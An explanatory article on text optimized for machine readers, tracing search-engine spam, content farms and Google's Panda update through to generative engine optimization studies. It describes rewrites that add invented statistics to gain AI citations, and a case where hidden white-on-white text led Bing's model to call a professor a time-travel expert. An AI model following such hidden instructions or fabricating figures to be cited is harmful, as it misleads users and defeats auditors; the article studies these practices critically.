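# Human writing reshaped to suit machine readers, and what that means for oversight of AI

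## Machine readers and why writers adjust to them

Writing for machine readers means shaping a text to suit a program that will rank, score, summarize, quote or learn from it. The practice grew up around search engines. Pages near the top of the search results draw far more visitors than those lower down, so website owners began changing their pages to rank higher. This work, called search engine optimization (SEO), became a multibillion-dollar industry. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, writers have also had large language models as readers. These programs learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. They learn from web pages and also use them to answer questions, so people concerned with the oversight of AI take an interest in who writes those pages and for whom.

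*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) introduced generative engine optimization, which means changing a page so that AI search systems retrieve, quote or cite it more. In one example, a language model added statistics to an article on whether robots should replace human workers. The original said that the robots had come "not to destroy our lives, but to disrupt our work". The rewrite added to that sentence "with a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade". After the rewrite, the page's prominence in the AI system's answer rose by 65.5%. If anything, the new clause makes the page worse for a human reader, because it names no source and nobody could check it without first finding out what "robotic involvement" counts.

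Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, compared whole product pages in the same way. They invented 80 brands of obscure goods, such as an "anoxic sourdough crock", and put six pages online for each, all describing a product with the same specifications at nearly the same price. One page used text from a template, and the other five used versions of that text rewritten by existing optimization methods, one per page. The team gave chatbots the six addresses and asked for a ranking. If wording made no difference, the template page would come first about 17% of the time. ChatGPT put it first for 2.5% of the brands, Grok for none and Gemini for 10%.

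A method called CORE won most often on all three. However, the researchers had tuned it partly on ChatGPT's own rankings, and the original descriptions came from a template, so the rewrites were not compared with skilled human prose. Claude, which received the text directly rather than as live pages, ranked the original first for 44.9% of the brands and gave CORE the worst average rank. A page "written for machines" may therefore suit one machine and not another. The rewriting also made some descriptions less accurate. An automatic check flagged 86 of the 400 rewritten descriptions for numbers that the specifications did not support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". Eighty of these came from a method whose instructions ask for compelling statistics and permit hypothetical ones.

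### Optimized text and AI-generated text

Text counts as optimized because of its purpose, although language models did the rewriting in both experiments. Optimized text is text that someone has changed, by hand or with software, to suit a machine reader. A recipe that a cook pads by hand to rank higher is one example. AI-generated text is text that a language model produced for any audience, such as a birthday poem that a chatbot writes without trying to suit a machine reader. Google's spam policy also goes by purpose, forbidding large amounts of web content that exists mainly to manipulate rankings, "no matter how it's created".

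In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) used a one-sentence prompt to ask seven language models to rewrite Amazon listings so that another language model would rank them higher, then measured how far each listing moved in a field of ten. Listings rewritten by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose 0.57 of a place on average, while those rewritten by GPT-4o-mini fell 0.36, so machine authorship was no advantage in itself. However, in *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval*, Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2025) cite earlier experiments in which ranking programs built on language models were biased towards text written by language models.

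### Four kinds of machine reader

A search ranker puts pages in order for a query. Google's *How Search Works* describes three stages. In crawling, programs follow links from known pages to new ones and download what they find. In indexing, Google's software analyses each page's text, title and images, groups similar pages, picks one to represent each group and stores the results in a very large database called the index. When someone types a query, the search engine finds matching pages in the index and sorts them using a ranking function. Google's ranking function draws on hundreds of factors, whereas the earliest search engines mostly counted words. A page can drop out at any stage. Writers hope the ranker will place their pages high in the list.

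A scoring program gives a single text a mark or a verdict. Examples include automatic essay graders, software that screens job applications, and a language model that a busy reviewer asks for an opinion of a manuscript. Nachimovsky and colleagues, using their own paper as an example, say that authors who suspect reviewers rely on language models have a reason to write for those models, which makes the review partly a test of how well a paper suits the software. An applicant or author usually learns only the verdict and seldom sees the texts that did better.

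An answer engine retrieves pages and has a language model write one answer from them, usually with citations. In the process Aggarwal and colleagues describe, one model splits the user's question into simpler queries, and a search engine retrieves matching pages from its index. A second model summarizes each page, and a third writes the answer and attaches the sources. Google calls the splitting "query fan-out" and gives the example of a question about a weedy lawn, which becomes separate searches on herbicides, chemical-free weeding and prevention. A page therefore goes through two rounds of selection, first at retrieval and again when the model picks what to use. A writer can succeed with one quotable sentence, even if the user never opens the page.

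A model learns from a training corpus long before anyone asks it a question. Its developers assemble this body of text, which may include much of the public web. The model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and software compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. This process repeats across the corpus. Any effect a page has is somewhere in those numbers, with no citation and no place in a list, so the page's author has almost no way to tell whether it had an effect at all.

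The same page can serve several of these purposes, and site owners have begun to treat them separately. Cloudflare delivers web pages on behalf of other sites, and its *Introducing Markdown for Agents* (2026) describes a label with separate permissions for search, for use as input to AI systems and for AI training. At launch, Cloudflare set all three to "yes" in the pages it converts for AI agents.

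### The feedback loop

Writers adjust because the program decides who reaches an audience, and because they can often see which texts come out on top. The process runs in a loop:

1. No program can measure quality directly, so its designers have it measure something that tends to go with quality, such as how often a page uses the words of the query or how many other sites link to it. Pages with more of that feature rise.
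2. Writers study the winners. Search companies do not disclose their full ranking functions, and as *CSP* (2025), a paper on simulated ranking contests, points out, past rankings are then the only signal writers have.
3. They copy whatever the winners seem to have in common, a habit that researchers call herding.
4. The stock of text changes. Pages on a subject grow more alike, and a game-theoretic analysis that *Driving the Herd* (2021) cites found that common ranking functions lead publishers, taken together, to cover fewer topics.
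5. The feature now says less about quality, because many pages have it only for the sake of rank. Search engineers long took it as an axiom that a page which uses a query word more often deserves a higher score. Nachimovsky and colleagues note that this no longer holds once authors add the word to win.

The search company then looks for a better feature, and the loop starts again. *The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization*, a 2024 essay by Bruce Schneier and Judith Donath on Schneier on Security, describes two rounds of this. Early search engines relied on keywords until scammers hid misleading ones in their pages. Google responded by counting links between sites, and scammers built link farms to supply them. Writers also adjust to rumoured rules, whether or not the rumours are true. When word spread that Google considered how long visitors stayed on a page, authors padded their material.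 Schneier and Donath think this may be one reason why online recipes so often begin with pages of reminiscence.

It is harder to establish how much of the web this loop explains. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) found similarities between changes to real web pages and changes made by contestants in ranking competitions, but had no direct evidence that the real pages' publishers were trying to rank higher. Settling that seems to require query logs from commercial search engines. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats the choice of ranking function as a direct influence on what publishers do, but its model assumes that publishers know the function, and on the real web they have to guess.

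Google tells website owners in its guide that they don't need to write in any special way for its AI features, because its systems can recognize synonyms and general meaning. The Gemini result from Kong and colleagues is hard to square with that advice, since Gemini put CORE's rewrites first for 66.3% of the brands when the products differed in little but wording. But it doesn't refute the advice, because the researchers gave Gemini the six addresses, so the pages never had to get past the ranking and spam filters of Google Search.

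### Goodhart's law, and which adaptation does harm

The decline at the end of the loop is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Once people stand to gain by raising a measure, it stops tracking what it stood for. Current Affairs' *How SEO Is Gentrifying the Internet* (2020) gives an example from Rover.com, a pet-sitting site, which had published a page on whether cats can eat blueberries. The title matched the search exactly, a section break seemed to introduce a direct answer, and the text quoted a real veterinarian at length, but the page ran to nearly 850 words without answering the question. A matching title, a clear heading and an expert's opinion are all reasonable signs of a useful page, but this page had all three and wasn't useful.

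The law causes harm where a writer can raise the measure without improving the text. Clear headings are mostly harmless because people use them to find the relevant passage, just as a program may, and Google recommends them for the sake of human visitors. Empty repetition, however, does nothing for the reader. Google's spam policy illustrates "keyword stuffing" with a short passage that mentions app store credit five times in four sentences and tells the visitor almost nothing about it. The policy also bans hidden text, such as white words on a white background, and cloaking, which means showing a search engine one page and human visitors another. It now covers attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers as well as rankings.

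Many changes fall somewhere between adding headings and keyword stuffing. Google's John Mueller, in a reply that the trade site Search Engine Roundtable reprinted, wrote that there is sometimes "no clear border" between optimized pages, over-optimized ones and spam. A workable test is to ask whether a change would still help a person if no program ever processed the page. A heading passes this test, as does a true and relevant statistic, but a statistic invented to attract a citation fails.

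Some evidence suggests that the program's designers can push writers toward harmless rewriting. Bagga and colleagues instructed their ranking models to penalize misleading or manipulative listings, then used an optimizer to search for rewriting instructions that would raise rank without detection. One run began with instructions to use extreme superlatives, and the ranking models flagged every listing written that way. By the end of the run, they flagged fewer than 8%, and the instructions had shifted toward sober, factual prose that raised rank slightly. But only one seller rewrote at a time in the experiment. Bagga and colleagues leave open whether listings would become more or less informative if many sellers optimized against one another, and the feedback loop depends on that competition.

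### What could get worse

Human legibility is how well a person can understand a text, find what matters in it and check its claims. Complaints about it are common. Pixel Envy's *For Google* quotes the journalist Nilay Patel, who wrote that search engines can now often make sense of the web more easily than people can. That is an impression, and measuring legibility would require comparing people who read the original version of a page with people who read the optimized one. Legibility would have declined if the second group took longer to find an answer, understood less of the page or failed more often to trace a claim to its source, but not if they merely disliked the style.

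Schneier and Donath predicted that sites optimized for language models would drive out good writing and so degrade later models. The direct way to test this is to train two models on corpora of equal size, one with a larger share of optimized text, and compare them on the same tasks. Worse training data would lead to lower accuracy, less varied writing, or more repetition of planted claims. Both corpora must contain the same share of AI-generated text, since otherwise that text could be the cause of any decline.

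Auditability is how well an outsider can establish what an AI system read, why it answered as it did and whether it behaves as its developer claims. It gets worse if auditors can no longer recover the pages behind an answer, if programs receive text that human visitors to the same address do not see, or if a system does well on published tests but badly on fresh ones of the same kind. In one small case, Mark Riedl, a computer science professor, put a note on his website, in white text on a white background, asking Bing to say he was a time travel expert, and Bing's language model soon did. Anyone who checked the page in a browser would have seen nothing to explain the answer. By the time Schneier and Donath wrote about it, Bing had stopped giving that answer, so an auditor could no longer have reproduced it.

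## Writing for early search engines, 1995 to 2011

Web authors were hiding words from their visitors in the 1990s, long before Mark Riedl used white-on-white text to fool Bing. The trick worked because of how search engines scored pages, which Stanley explained to librarians in *Keyword Spamming* in about 1997. When someone typed "London" into Excite or AltaVista, two popular search engines of the time, the engine found pages containing the word and ranked them by how often and where it appeared.

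Under this kind of scoring, repeating a phrase could raise a page's rank. *Spam*, a section of a 2008 textbook from Cambridge University Press, gives the example of a search for "maui golf real estate". People who searched for that were probably thinking of buying property, so sellers badly wanted to rank first, and they could do so by repeating the phrase many times. This keyword stuffing irritated visitors, and *Spam* describes how more sophisticated spammers hid the repeated words by printing them in the same colour as the background.

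Authors could also hide words in the keywords meta tag, a line of a page's code that browsers do not display. The tag was meant for listing a page's subjects, and AltaVista used it for indexing. Stanley reproduces the tag from the website of Heaven's Gate, a cult whose members killed themselves together in 1997. It repeats each of twelve terms, including "ufo", "millennium" and "Jesus", six or seven times in a row. The site also had a long list of keywords in black on a black background. Other authors filled their tags with words about sex, whatever their pages were about, because so many people searched for those words.

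A trick that worked on one engine could fail on another. A message to a 1990s mailing list, *More ways to spam search engines?*, describes a page with twelve title tags, ten of them full of keywords. The page ranked first on AltaVista and fifteenth on WebCrawler, and the tester could not find it on Infoseek.

By 1996 the practice was known as "spamdexing". Quinion (1997), who collects new English words, thought the name might not last, because search companies were working hard to make their software disregard such pages. Some engines had begun to ignore a word that appeared more than six or seven times in a row. But as Stanley pointed out, an author could get around this limit by alternating words, as in "London hotels London hotels".

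### Why repetition stopped paying

A sturdier defence is to make each extra mention worth less than the one before. BM25, a scoring formula that researchers developed in the 1990s, works this way. With a common setting, and without its correction for the length of the page, the score for one query word is

tf × 2.2 / (tf + 1.2)

where tf, short for term frequency, is the number of times the word appears on the page.

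| Mentions of the word | Score from a raw count | Score from BM25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.77 |
| 50 | 50 | 2.15 |

A page with fifty mentions of a word scores ten times as high as a page with five under a raw count, but only about a fifth higher under BM25, where the score stays below 2.2 however often the word appears. If a query has two equally rare words, a page that already uses the first word five times gains 0.37 by using it another 45 times, but 1.0 by using the second word once. An author therefore does better to cover everything the searcher asked about than to repeat one word. However, a hidden or irrelevant mention counts as much as an honest one, so the formula removes the reward for stuffing without making pages more truthful.

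Google's first ranking function also limited the credit a page got for repeating a word. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), Google's founders, Brin and Page, then at Stanford University, wrote that this credit rises at first but soon tapers off, "so that more than a certain count will not help". They had seen a major search engine respond to a search for "Bill Clinton" with a page that contained only a picture and the words "Bill Clinton Sucks". The page was so short that it matched the query almost perfectly.

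### Counting links

Brin and Page's main answer was to use evidence from outside the page. A link from one site to another is a little like a citation in an academic paper, and an author can't add citations to other people's papers. Their measure, PageRank, gives every page a score that depends on the pages linking to it:

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn))

Here T1 to Tn are the pages that link to page A, and C(T1) is the number of links going out from T1. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to, and the damping factor d, usually 0.85, reduces the share each linked page receives. Every score depends on other scores, so a computer starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the numbers settle. Brin and Page compared the result to a "random surfer" who keeps clicking on links but occasionally gets bored and jumps to a random page. The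 surfer often ends up on pages with a high PageRank.

Suppose a well-known page has a score of 4 and links to two others. It gives each of them 0.85 × 4 / 2, or 1.7. A new page that nobody links to has a score of 0.15, and if it contains a single link, it passes on about 0.13. So one link from the well-known page is worth about thirteen links from unknown ones. This protects well against an author with a few friends, but not against someone who can easily create thousands of pages, which is why the link farms that Schneier and Donath describe could work. Brin and Page thought that one variant, in which the bored surfer always jumps to a chosen page or group of pages, could make it "nearly impossible" to deliberately mislead the system. *Spam* reports that by 2008 spammers were putting considerable effort into subverting link analysis, which every web search engine had by then adopted.

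Google also stopped using the keywords meta tag. Brin and Page had already written that such labels had largely failed on the web, because people abused any text that visitors could not see. The public learned of the change much later. In September 2009, Google (2009) was still answering site owners' questions about the tag, including whether a business should worry about a rival putting the business's name in its own tag. The business had no reason to worry, because Google's web search had not used the tag for years. People have since compared the tag with llms.txt, a file that some site owners publish for language models.

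### Headlines for search engines

By the middle of the 2000s, people who did not consider themselves spammers were writing for search engines too. In April 2006 The New York Times ran an article headlined "This Boring Headline Is Written for Google". According to its opening, reprinted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New York Times Changes Web Only Headlines To Be Search Engine Friendly* (2006), journalists had always assumed they were writing for readers and editors, but now there was a "third important arbiter", the software that ranked news articles for search engines.

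Five years later Karen Stabiner interviewed journalists about the change for the Columbia Journalism Review and found them sharply divided. Jerry Monti, who trained journalists at the University of California, Berkeley, thought it made writing more honest and less self-indulgent. For ordinary news he recommended keywords in the headline and first sentence, short paragraphs, subheadings, bulleted lists and sentences of about seventeen words. Dorian Benkoil, a journalist turned consultant, argued that people and search engines need much the same thing. Someone looking at search results often sees only a headline and a little text, and is less likely to click on a headline that is "cutesy or elliptical".

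Gene Weingarten, a Washington Post columnist, called search optimization "the journalistic equivalent of a self-administered prefrontal lobotomy". He had protested by publishing a column online as "Gene Weingarten column mentions Lady Gaga", though its print headline was "A Digital Salute to Online Journalism". He objected to the loss of wit, and he also objected to the loss of surprise, because people who search find only what they were already looking for, whereas a newspaper page shows them other things.

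Most of Monti's advice would still help readers if no program processed the page. He said his own research showed that sentences become harder to follow when they run much past seventeen words, though nobody in Stabiner's article compared how well readers understood optimized and ordinary stories. Harry Shearer, an actor and humorist who wrote for The Huffington Post, worried less about plain headlines than about editors choosing stories by their search rankings, which he thought would leave readers with celebrities and political shouting. He also blamed hurried readers more than the software. Anjali Mullany of the New York Daily News thought none of this was new, since news organizations had always made decisions with circulation and ratings in mind.

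Science writers had the same worry about the choice of subject. The Scientific American blog post *SEO Writing And How It's Changing Science Writing Online* discusses advice from Wil Reynolds, the founder of an internet agency, who told writers never to put words where they don't belong and to look instead for topics that could do well in search. The post warns that writers who followed this advice would crowd into sensational subjects and those already in the news, and neglect equally important ones. It does not call search optimization good or bad overall, since optimization can bring writers the readers they want.

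### Content farms

Newsrooms mostly reworded stories they had already decided to run, but Demand Media, a California company founded in 2006, used search data to decide what to commission. Critics called it and its competitors content farms. MediaShift's *Your Guide to Next Generation Content Farms* (2010) points out that About.com and Weblogs Inc. had already built their content around popular searches. Demand did so on a much larger scale.

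Daniel Roth, who had written about Demand for Wired, explained its method in *News Ex Machina*, a 2009 WNYC Studios radio interview. The company's software might detect that people were searching for "cake" and "butterfly" together, that advertisers paid well to appear beside those words, and that few pages contained both. It then looked for longer searches that included the two words. One proofreader earned eight cents for turning the results into the title "How to Make Cake Decorating Butterflies", and another earned eight cents for changing it to "How to Make Butterflies for Cake Decorating". A freelancer wrote the article for $15 and a copy editor checked it for $2.50, bringing the total fees to less than $18. Roth said that the software's titles were worth five times as much as those Demand's editors had thought up.

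Demand was producing about 4,000 articles and videos a day when Roth spoke. By the second quarter of 2010 the figure was over 5,700, according to the company filing that CBS News' *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy* examined. That July Nicholas Spangler, a laid-off Miami Herald reporter, spent a week working for the company. According to his account in Columbia Journalism Review, *In Demand* (2010), he could choose from about 270,000 titles on most days, which typically paid $3 to $15 each. His first article, on the medicinal uses of a tree, took three hours and earned $15. He spoke to no doctors and thought the article might be wrong. After that he looked for easy titles and did less research.

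Spangler couldn't resist the title "How to Set Up a Pony Ride with No Ponies". His first draft suggested renting a pony, and an editor sent it back because the title specified a ride without one. His second draft proposed animatronic ponies, small horses and yaks. The editor replied that a website about yaks listed many activities but not riding. Someone at an ordinary magazine would probably have dropped the title, but Demand started with titles and required articles to fit them.

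Spangler made $360 for a little over forty hours, or about $9 an hour. Hayley Harrison, whom Demand put forward as one of its best writers, had published around 7,000 pieces and could make $60 an hour when she pushed herself. In ISOJ's *Keynote*, a Demand executive put the usual figure at about $25. All three figures may be right, because Demand paid a flat fee for each article, so hourly earnings depended mainly on speed. Taking time to check facts therefore lowered a writer's hourly pay.

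The farms did answer questions that no newspaper would have found worth the cost, and Roth thought Demand's seven steps for getting wasps out of a swimming pool were pretty good. He called some of the other articles worthless. An article could make money for Demand without being good, as long as people kept finding it. The company spread the cost of each article over five years because it expected most of them to keep attracting readers, according to Fortune's *Lack of demand for Demand Media* (2010). That plan depended on Google's ranking function as much as on the articles, since Google supplied 60% of the traffic to eHow, Demand's best-known site.

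### The Panda update

In February 2011, Google changed its ranking function in an update later known as Panda. It announced the change in *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011), and said it noticeably affected 11.8% of queries, at first only in the United States. The update lowered the rankings of sites that copied from others, added little or were "just not very useful", and raised those with original research, reporting and analysis. Google then compared the results with data from a browser extension that let people block sites they disliked. Panda had not used this data, yet it dealt with 84% of the several dozen sites that people blocked most. This is decent evidence that Panda demoted bad sites, but it doesn't show how many good sites were demoted too.

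In April, Google (2011) extended Panda to English-language searches worldwide and added new signals, which affected about another 2% of US queries. In some cases these signals included which sites people had blocked, so the blocking data could no longer serve as an independent check. In August, Google extended the update to other languages, where it typically affected 6–9% of queries, according to its *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011).

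At first Panda seemed to miss eHow, its most obvious target. Fortune's *Who got knocked in Google's algorithm update* (2011) reported figures from Sistrix, a firm that tracks search rankings, in which eHow gained visibility while its competitor Mahalo lost it. After the April extension, Sistrix estimated that eHow's visibility had fallen by 66%. According to Adweek's *Demand Media*, Demand called reports of its losses "significantly overstated". But in its *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2011, the company acknowledged a "substantial reduction" in visitors from Google. It dated the fall in eHow's traffic to the second quarter, which fits the April extension better than the February launch.

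Mangalindan (2011), in *Analysts like Demand Media. Its writers?*, put the losses at 20% of Demand's visitors from search and 12% of eHow's page views. By November the company's shares had fallen nearly 69% since it went public in January, although its third-quarter revenue had risen from $65 million to $78 million in a year. Demand had once offered its freelancers tens of thousands of assignments a day, but now they saw 500 or fewer. One former newspaper editor got up at midnight to wait for new titles and claimed whatever appeared without reading it.

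eHow's US visitors fell from 70.5 million in March 2011 to 46.3 million in September 2013, according to Benton's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*. The Panda update probably wasn't the only cause, since Google kept changing its ranking function and Demand Media, eHow's owner, had cut back on new articles.

### What each side learned

Before going public, Demand Media warned investors that search engines might decide its content was unacceptable (quoted in Search Engine Land's *Demand Media’s IPO*). It later removed junk articles, halved the number of ad slots on its pages and looked for readers through newsletters and social media. An executive told Digiday, "We used to be very myopic in our focus on search" (*Demand Media tries to remake its content farm image*).

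Google had moved from judging individual pages to judging whole sites. In *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011), it told publishers that poor content on one part of a site could lower the rankings of the rest. This threatened the farms' basic method, because a weak article that once cost its publisher only $18 could now also hurt good ones. Google kept its signals secret so that people could not game them. As a result, some publishers blamed Panda for drops in rank that had other causes. Google had made more than a dozen further changes since Panda's launch, and outsiders had no reliable way to tell them apart.

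Instead of disclosing the signals, Google published 23 questions that it said its engineers asked themselves. One was whether a site chose its topics based on its readers' real interests or by guessing what might rank well. Others were whether an expert had written the article and whether many writers had mass-produced the site's content. The questions are sensible, but a publisher can also use them as a list of qualities to imitate. Rover.com's page on cats and blueberries, with its long quotations from a veterinarian, looked expert enough. Later studies measured whether the pages that ranked well after Panda were any better.

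## What search optimization did to web pages, 2011 to 2024

After the Panda update, thin articles could lower a whole site's ranking, and Google later stopped rewarding other old tricks. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025), a technical report on search quality, gives a short history. In 2012 the Penguin update reduced the value of spam links, including those from link farms. In 2015 Google added RankBrain, a machine-learning system that helped it interpret unusual searches. It later added BERT, a 2018 language model that uses the surrounding words to interpret each word. Repeating an exact phrase mattered less once the software could recognize other wordings with the same meaning.

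Writers turned to length and structure instead. By 2020, according to Current Affairs, the standard article was a series of sections, each with a large header, a few paragraphs and a bulleted or numbered list. This format can help a page rank, because a long text matches more searches and programs can use headings to identify what each passage is about. Rover.com's page on cats and blueberries, for example, also covered whether cats can eat fruit, which is a separate search. A heading in the form of a question, with a short answer below it, gives the search engine something to quote at the top of the results.

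In 2018 and 2019, Google gave more weight to credentials and citations on pages that could affect people's health, safety or money. Current Affairs describes the effect on a simple article about getting rid of blackheads. Any staff writer could once have signed it, but now it needed the name of a doctor whose career Google could look up, and regular updates even if nothing had changed. The essay concedes that most people would rather take medical advice from a doctor than from a stranger. But a doctor's name is good evidence only if the doctor did real work on the article.

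### How expert optimized pages look

For *Does Search Engine Optimization come along with high-quality content?*, Schultheiß, Häußler and Lewandowski (2022) collected Google's results for 15 health searches, such as acne and epilepsy, and used a program to identify optimized pages by signs such as an SEO plugin in the code. Fifty laypeople and eleven medical librarians then rated screenshots of the pages on a 101-point scale. For expertise, laypeople gave the optimized pages an average of 69.7 and the others 75.8, while the librarians gave them 67.1 and 77.0. Yet the optimized pages ranked higher in Google's results, with an average position of 35 against 41.

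This is weak evidence that optimization makes pages less expert. Of the seven qualities tested, including trustworthiness and understandability, only expertise showed a statistically significant difference (p = 0.044). Seven independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 30% of the time. The two groups of pages also came from different kinds of publishers. Commercial information, for example from drug companies, made up 36% of the optimized pages, while doctors' offices and clinics supplied 39% of the others. The participants may have trusted clinics more than companies. They responded better to the clear structure of the optimized pages, which drew twelve favourable comments and two unfavourable ones, compared with eight and five for the other pages.

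Pages for such a comparison are hard to find because most pages that people reach through Google show some optimization. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that at least 80% of all web pages use it. The estimate comes from *The influence of search engine optimization on Google's results* (Lewandowski, Sünkler and Yagci, 2021), which analysed 256,853 results for 1,914 searches. Because the sample came from Google, it is weak evidence about pages that Google rarely shows. The paper also describes a large share of the results as "at least probably optimized", a label that can include many unclear cases. In the medical study, which used the same program, 80% of the 1,059 results were optimized or probably optimized, but only 32% were clear cases. The program also counts every news site on its list as optimized. It puts a page in the non-optimized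 group only if the page lacks basics such as a title tag, so a page can count as optimized without being any worse for its readers.

### Recipes and the two reasons for length

Recipe pages became the best-known example of padding. BroBible's *Dear Food Bloggers, Stop Taking 97 Paragraphs To Give Us Recipes* parodies a page that doesn't reach the recipe until the 97th paragraph. John Mueller of Google, quoted in Search Engine Journal, said he received many complaints from people who wanted the recipe and had no time for "the life story".

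Bloggers often replied that Google left them no choice. The blogger behind Table for Two, a food site that gets most of its visitors from Google, says a post on chicken souvlaki has to explain what the dish is, where it comes from and what goes into it. Mueller has denied that word count affects a page's rank. Both could be right, because a ranking function that ignores length can still favour long pages if they match more searches. Ward, who writes for an SEO firm, explains that one recipe could rank for dozens or even hundreds of differently worded searches, so bloggers lengthened their introductions to fit in more keywords. By the time Google's software had become better at judging pages, nearly all recipe blogs were written this way, and there were few short pages for it to rank.

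Advertising is a separate reason for length, since many food blogs earn their money from advertisements on the page and a longer page has room for more of them. The position of the extra text suggests which reason matters more. Text meant only for a search engine could go below the recipe, where nobody would have to scroll past it, while text meant to expose visitors to advertisements works better above. Since bloggers so often put it above, advertising probably explains much of what annoys people, though some bloggers just like telling stories. Well and Full (2021) calls SEO the least important reason for writing a few paragraphs before each recipe.

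A shop's blog comes closer to showing the search incentive separately from the advertising incentive. Pixel Envy's *Inhuman Writing for Google Is Eating the Web* quotes the journalist Mia Sato on Jennifer Dziura, whose online gift shop uses AI tools to produce blog posts full of keywords. The posts bring in people searching for things like Mother's Day gifts, but Dziura says that people do not read the words. The shop needs these visitors to buy something, so it has little reason to make them scroll past advertisements. The two incentives are harder to separate on a food blog, which needs visitors from Google before it can show them advertisements. Kennedy, a food writer, says that recipe work usually pays only if a page gets many views, so bloggers have to reach a certain word count for SEO.

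When Kitchen Treaty's author surveyed the blog's readers, they split evenly between wanting a story with the recipe and wanting only the recipe. The author guessed, probably correctly, that people arriving from Google would be less patient than these regular readers.

Google has criticized padding for years without making it unprofitable. In January 2022 Mueller said that "fluff" makes it hard for search engines to work out what a page is about, and Search Engine Roundtable replied that Google seemed to prefer fluffy pages. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Recipe Bloggers* (2023) reports that in October 2023 Google's Danny Sullivan advised bloggers to give readers easy access to the key parts of a recipe. In January 2025 Google added a Butterbeer recipe to the guidelines for the people it employs to rate search results, as an example of a low-quality page. The ingredients were at the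 top, but Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Guidelines Warns Of Significant Scrolling On Recipe Blogs* (2025) quotes Google's objection that filler and advertisements made the useful parts hard to find.

### Product reviews

Review sites earn a commission when a visitor follows an affiliate link to a shop and buys something. A list of the ten best umbrellas has ten chances to earn a commission, so long lists pay well even without advertisements. Google's *Improving Product Review ranking, one year on* (2022) advised sites to explain why a product is the best, support the choice with first-hand evidence and include original pictures from tests. However, Montti, a search journalist, reports that Google does not manually check whether a page's claims are accurate. Google also said that claiming a "rigorous testing process" does not in itself raise a page's rank. A site can still make that claim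 to its readers without paying for any tests.

Bevendorff and colleagues studied what people find when they search for such reviews. They wrote 7,392 searches, each made up of the word "best" and a type of product, such as "best headphones" or "best anvils". For each search they saved the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They did this on August 24, 2022, and then about every two weeks from late October until September 19, 2023, collecting about 6.6 million results. DuckDuckGo's results were so similar to Bing's that it hardly counts as a separate case.

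To learn what a search engine would return if few people were trying to game it, the researchers also used ChatNoir, a research search engine. It ranks pages with BM25, the formula that limits how much a page gains from repeating a word. They used it to search ClueWeb22, a collection of 200 million popular web pages, and also measured the pages in the collection.

| | Google (Startpage) | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir | ClueWeb22 as a whole |
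| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pages with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% | 2.35% |
| Pages that looked like reviews | 54% | 59% | 59% | 39% | 7% |
| Spam sites among the most frequent sites | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% | not measured |

Google's share of pages with affiliate links is about twelve times that of ClueWeb22, mostly because searches for the "best" of something return reviews, which tend to have affiliate links. Even ChatNoir's share was about eight times ClueWeb22's. Comparing Google's 29% with ChatNoir's 18% is fairer, though ChatNoir's share may be lower partly because it had fewer reviews to choose from. According to the paper's abstract, the majority of search results use affiliate marketing, but on these figures the share is below half for every search engine.

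The researchers also sorted by hand 45 sites that often appeared in Google's results. They judged only one to be an authentic review site, with real product tests. Fourteen were magazines or newspapers that reviewed products on the side, fourteen were shops, and seven were "review farms", which produce product lists with little effort. The two sorters sometimes disagreed about whether a site was a magazine or a review farm, and in those cases they counted it as a magazine.

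Pages near the top of the results were on average longer than those further down, with more headings for the amount of text, more affiliate links and more repetitive wording. They also scored as easier to read on a Flesch formula, which uses the length of sentences and words. A page of short stock phrases can score well on such a formula even if it contains almost no information. Headings had also become more generic and shared fewer words with the text around them. After looking at some of the pages, the researchers suggested that those with many affiliate links had become lists of products with a little filler for each.

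### What the correlations can show

The correlation between a page's position and its number of affiliate links was −0.99, which is almost as strong as a correlation can be. It is negative because the top result is number 1, so pages nearer the top tended to have more links. But Bevendorff and colleagues calculated it from the average number of links at each position, and averaging can make a weak correlation among individual pages look strong.

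Suppose the lengths of individual pages have a standard deviation of 1,500 words, and the average page gets 20 words shorter with each step down the top 20. The correlation between position and length would be about −0.08, so a page's length would be almost useless for predicting its rank. But if you averaged the lengths of 100,000 pages at each position, the differences between individual pages would cancel out, and the correlation between position and average length would be stronger than −0.99. Bevendorff and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about individual pages from their plots, and they found that they could not predict a page's rank from their measures.

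A strong correlation across individual pages would still not establish the cause. A large publisher can afford long articles, and it also attracts links from other sites, which raise its rank. Reviews were more common near the top, so comparing first and twentieth place partly means comparing reviews with shops and other pages. Careful reviews of ten products also tend to be long and have many links to shops. The repetitive wording is ambiguous too, because one of the two measures of repetition, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, falls as a text gets longer, whoever wrote it. Optimization may well have produced the style, but to show this, researchers would have to change pages and see how their ranks respond, or follow the same pages as their publishers optimize them.

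### Updates that worked for a while

In August 2022 Google began a series of "helpful content" updates meant to demote pages written mainly to attract visitors from search engines. Bevendorff and colleagues' year of data covers three of these updates and three product-review updates. The August 2022 helpful-content update and the September review update had the largest combined effect. All the major sites fell in the rankings, and several spam sites disappeared.

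To track the worst pages, the researchers used the 95th percentile of affiliate links per page, the number that only one page in twenty exceeded. In Google's results it fell sharply after September 2022 and fell again after updates in February and April 2023, but it rose slowly between updates. Bing's figure dropped by almost 70% between February and August 2023, and nobody outside Microsoft could say why. Some spam sites began as apparently genuine review sites and later filled their pages with listings copied from Amazon.

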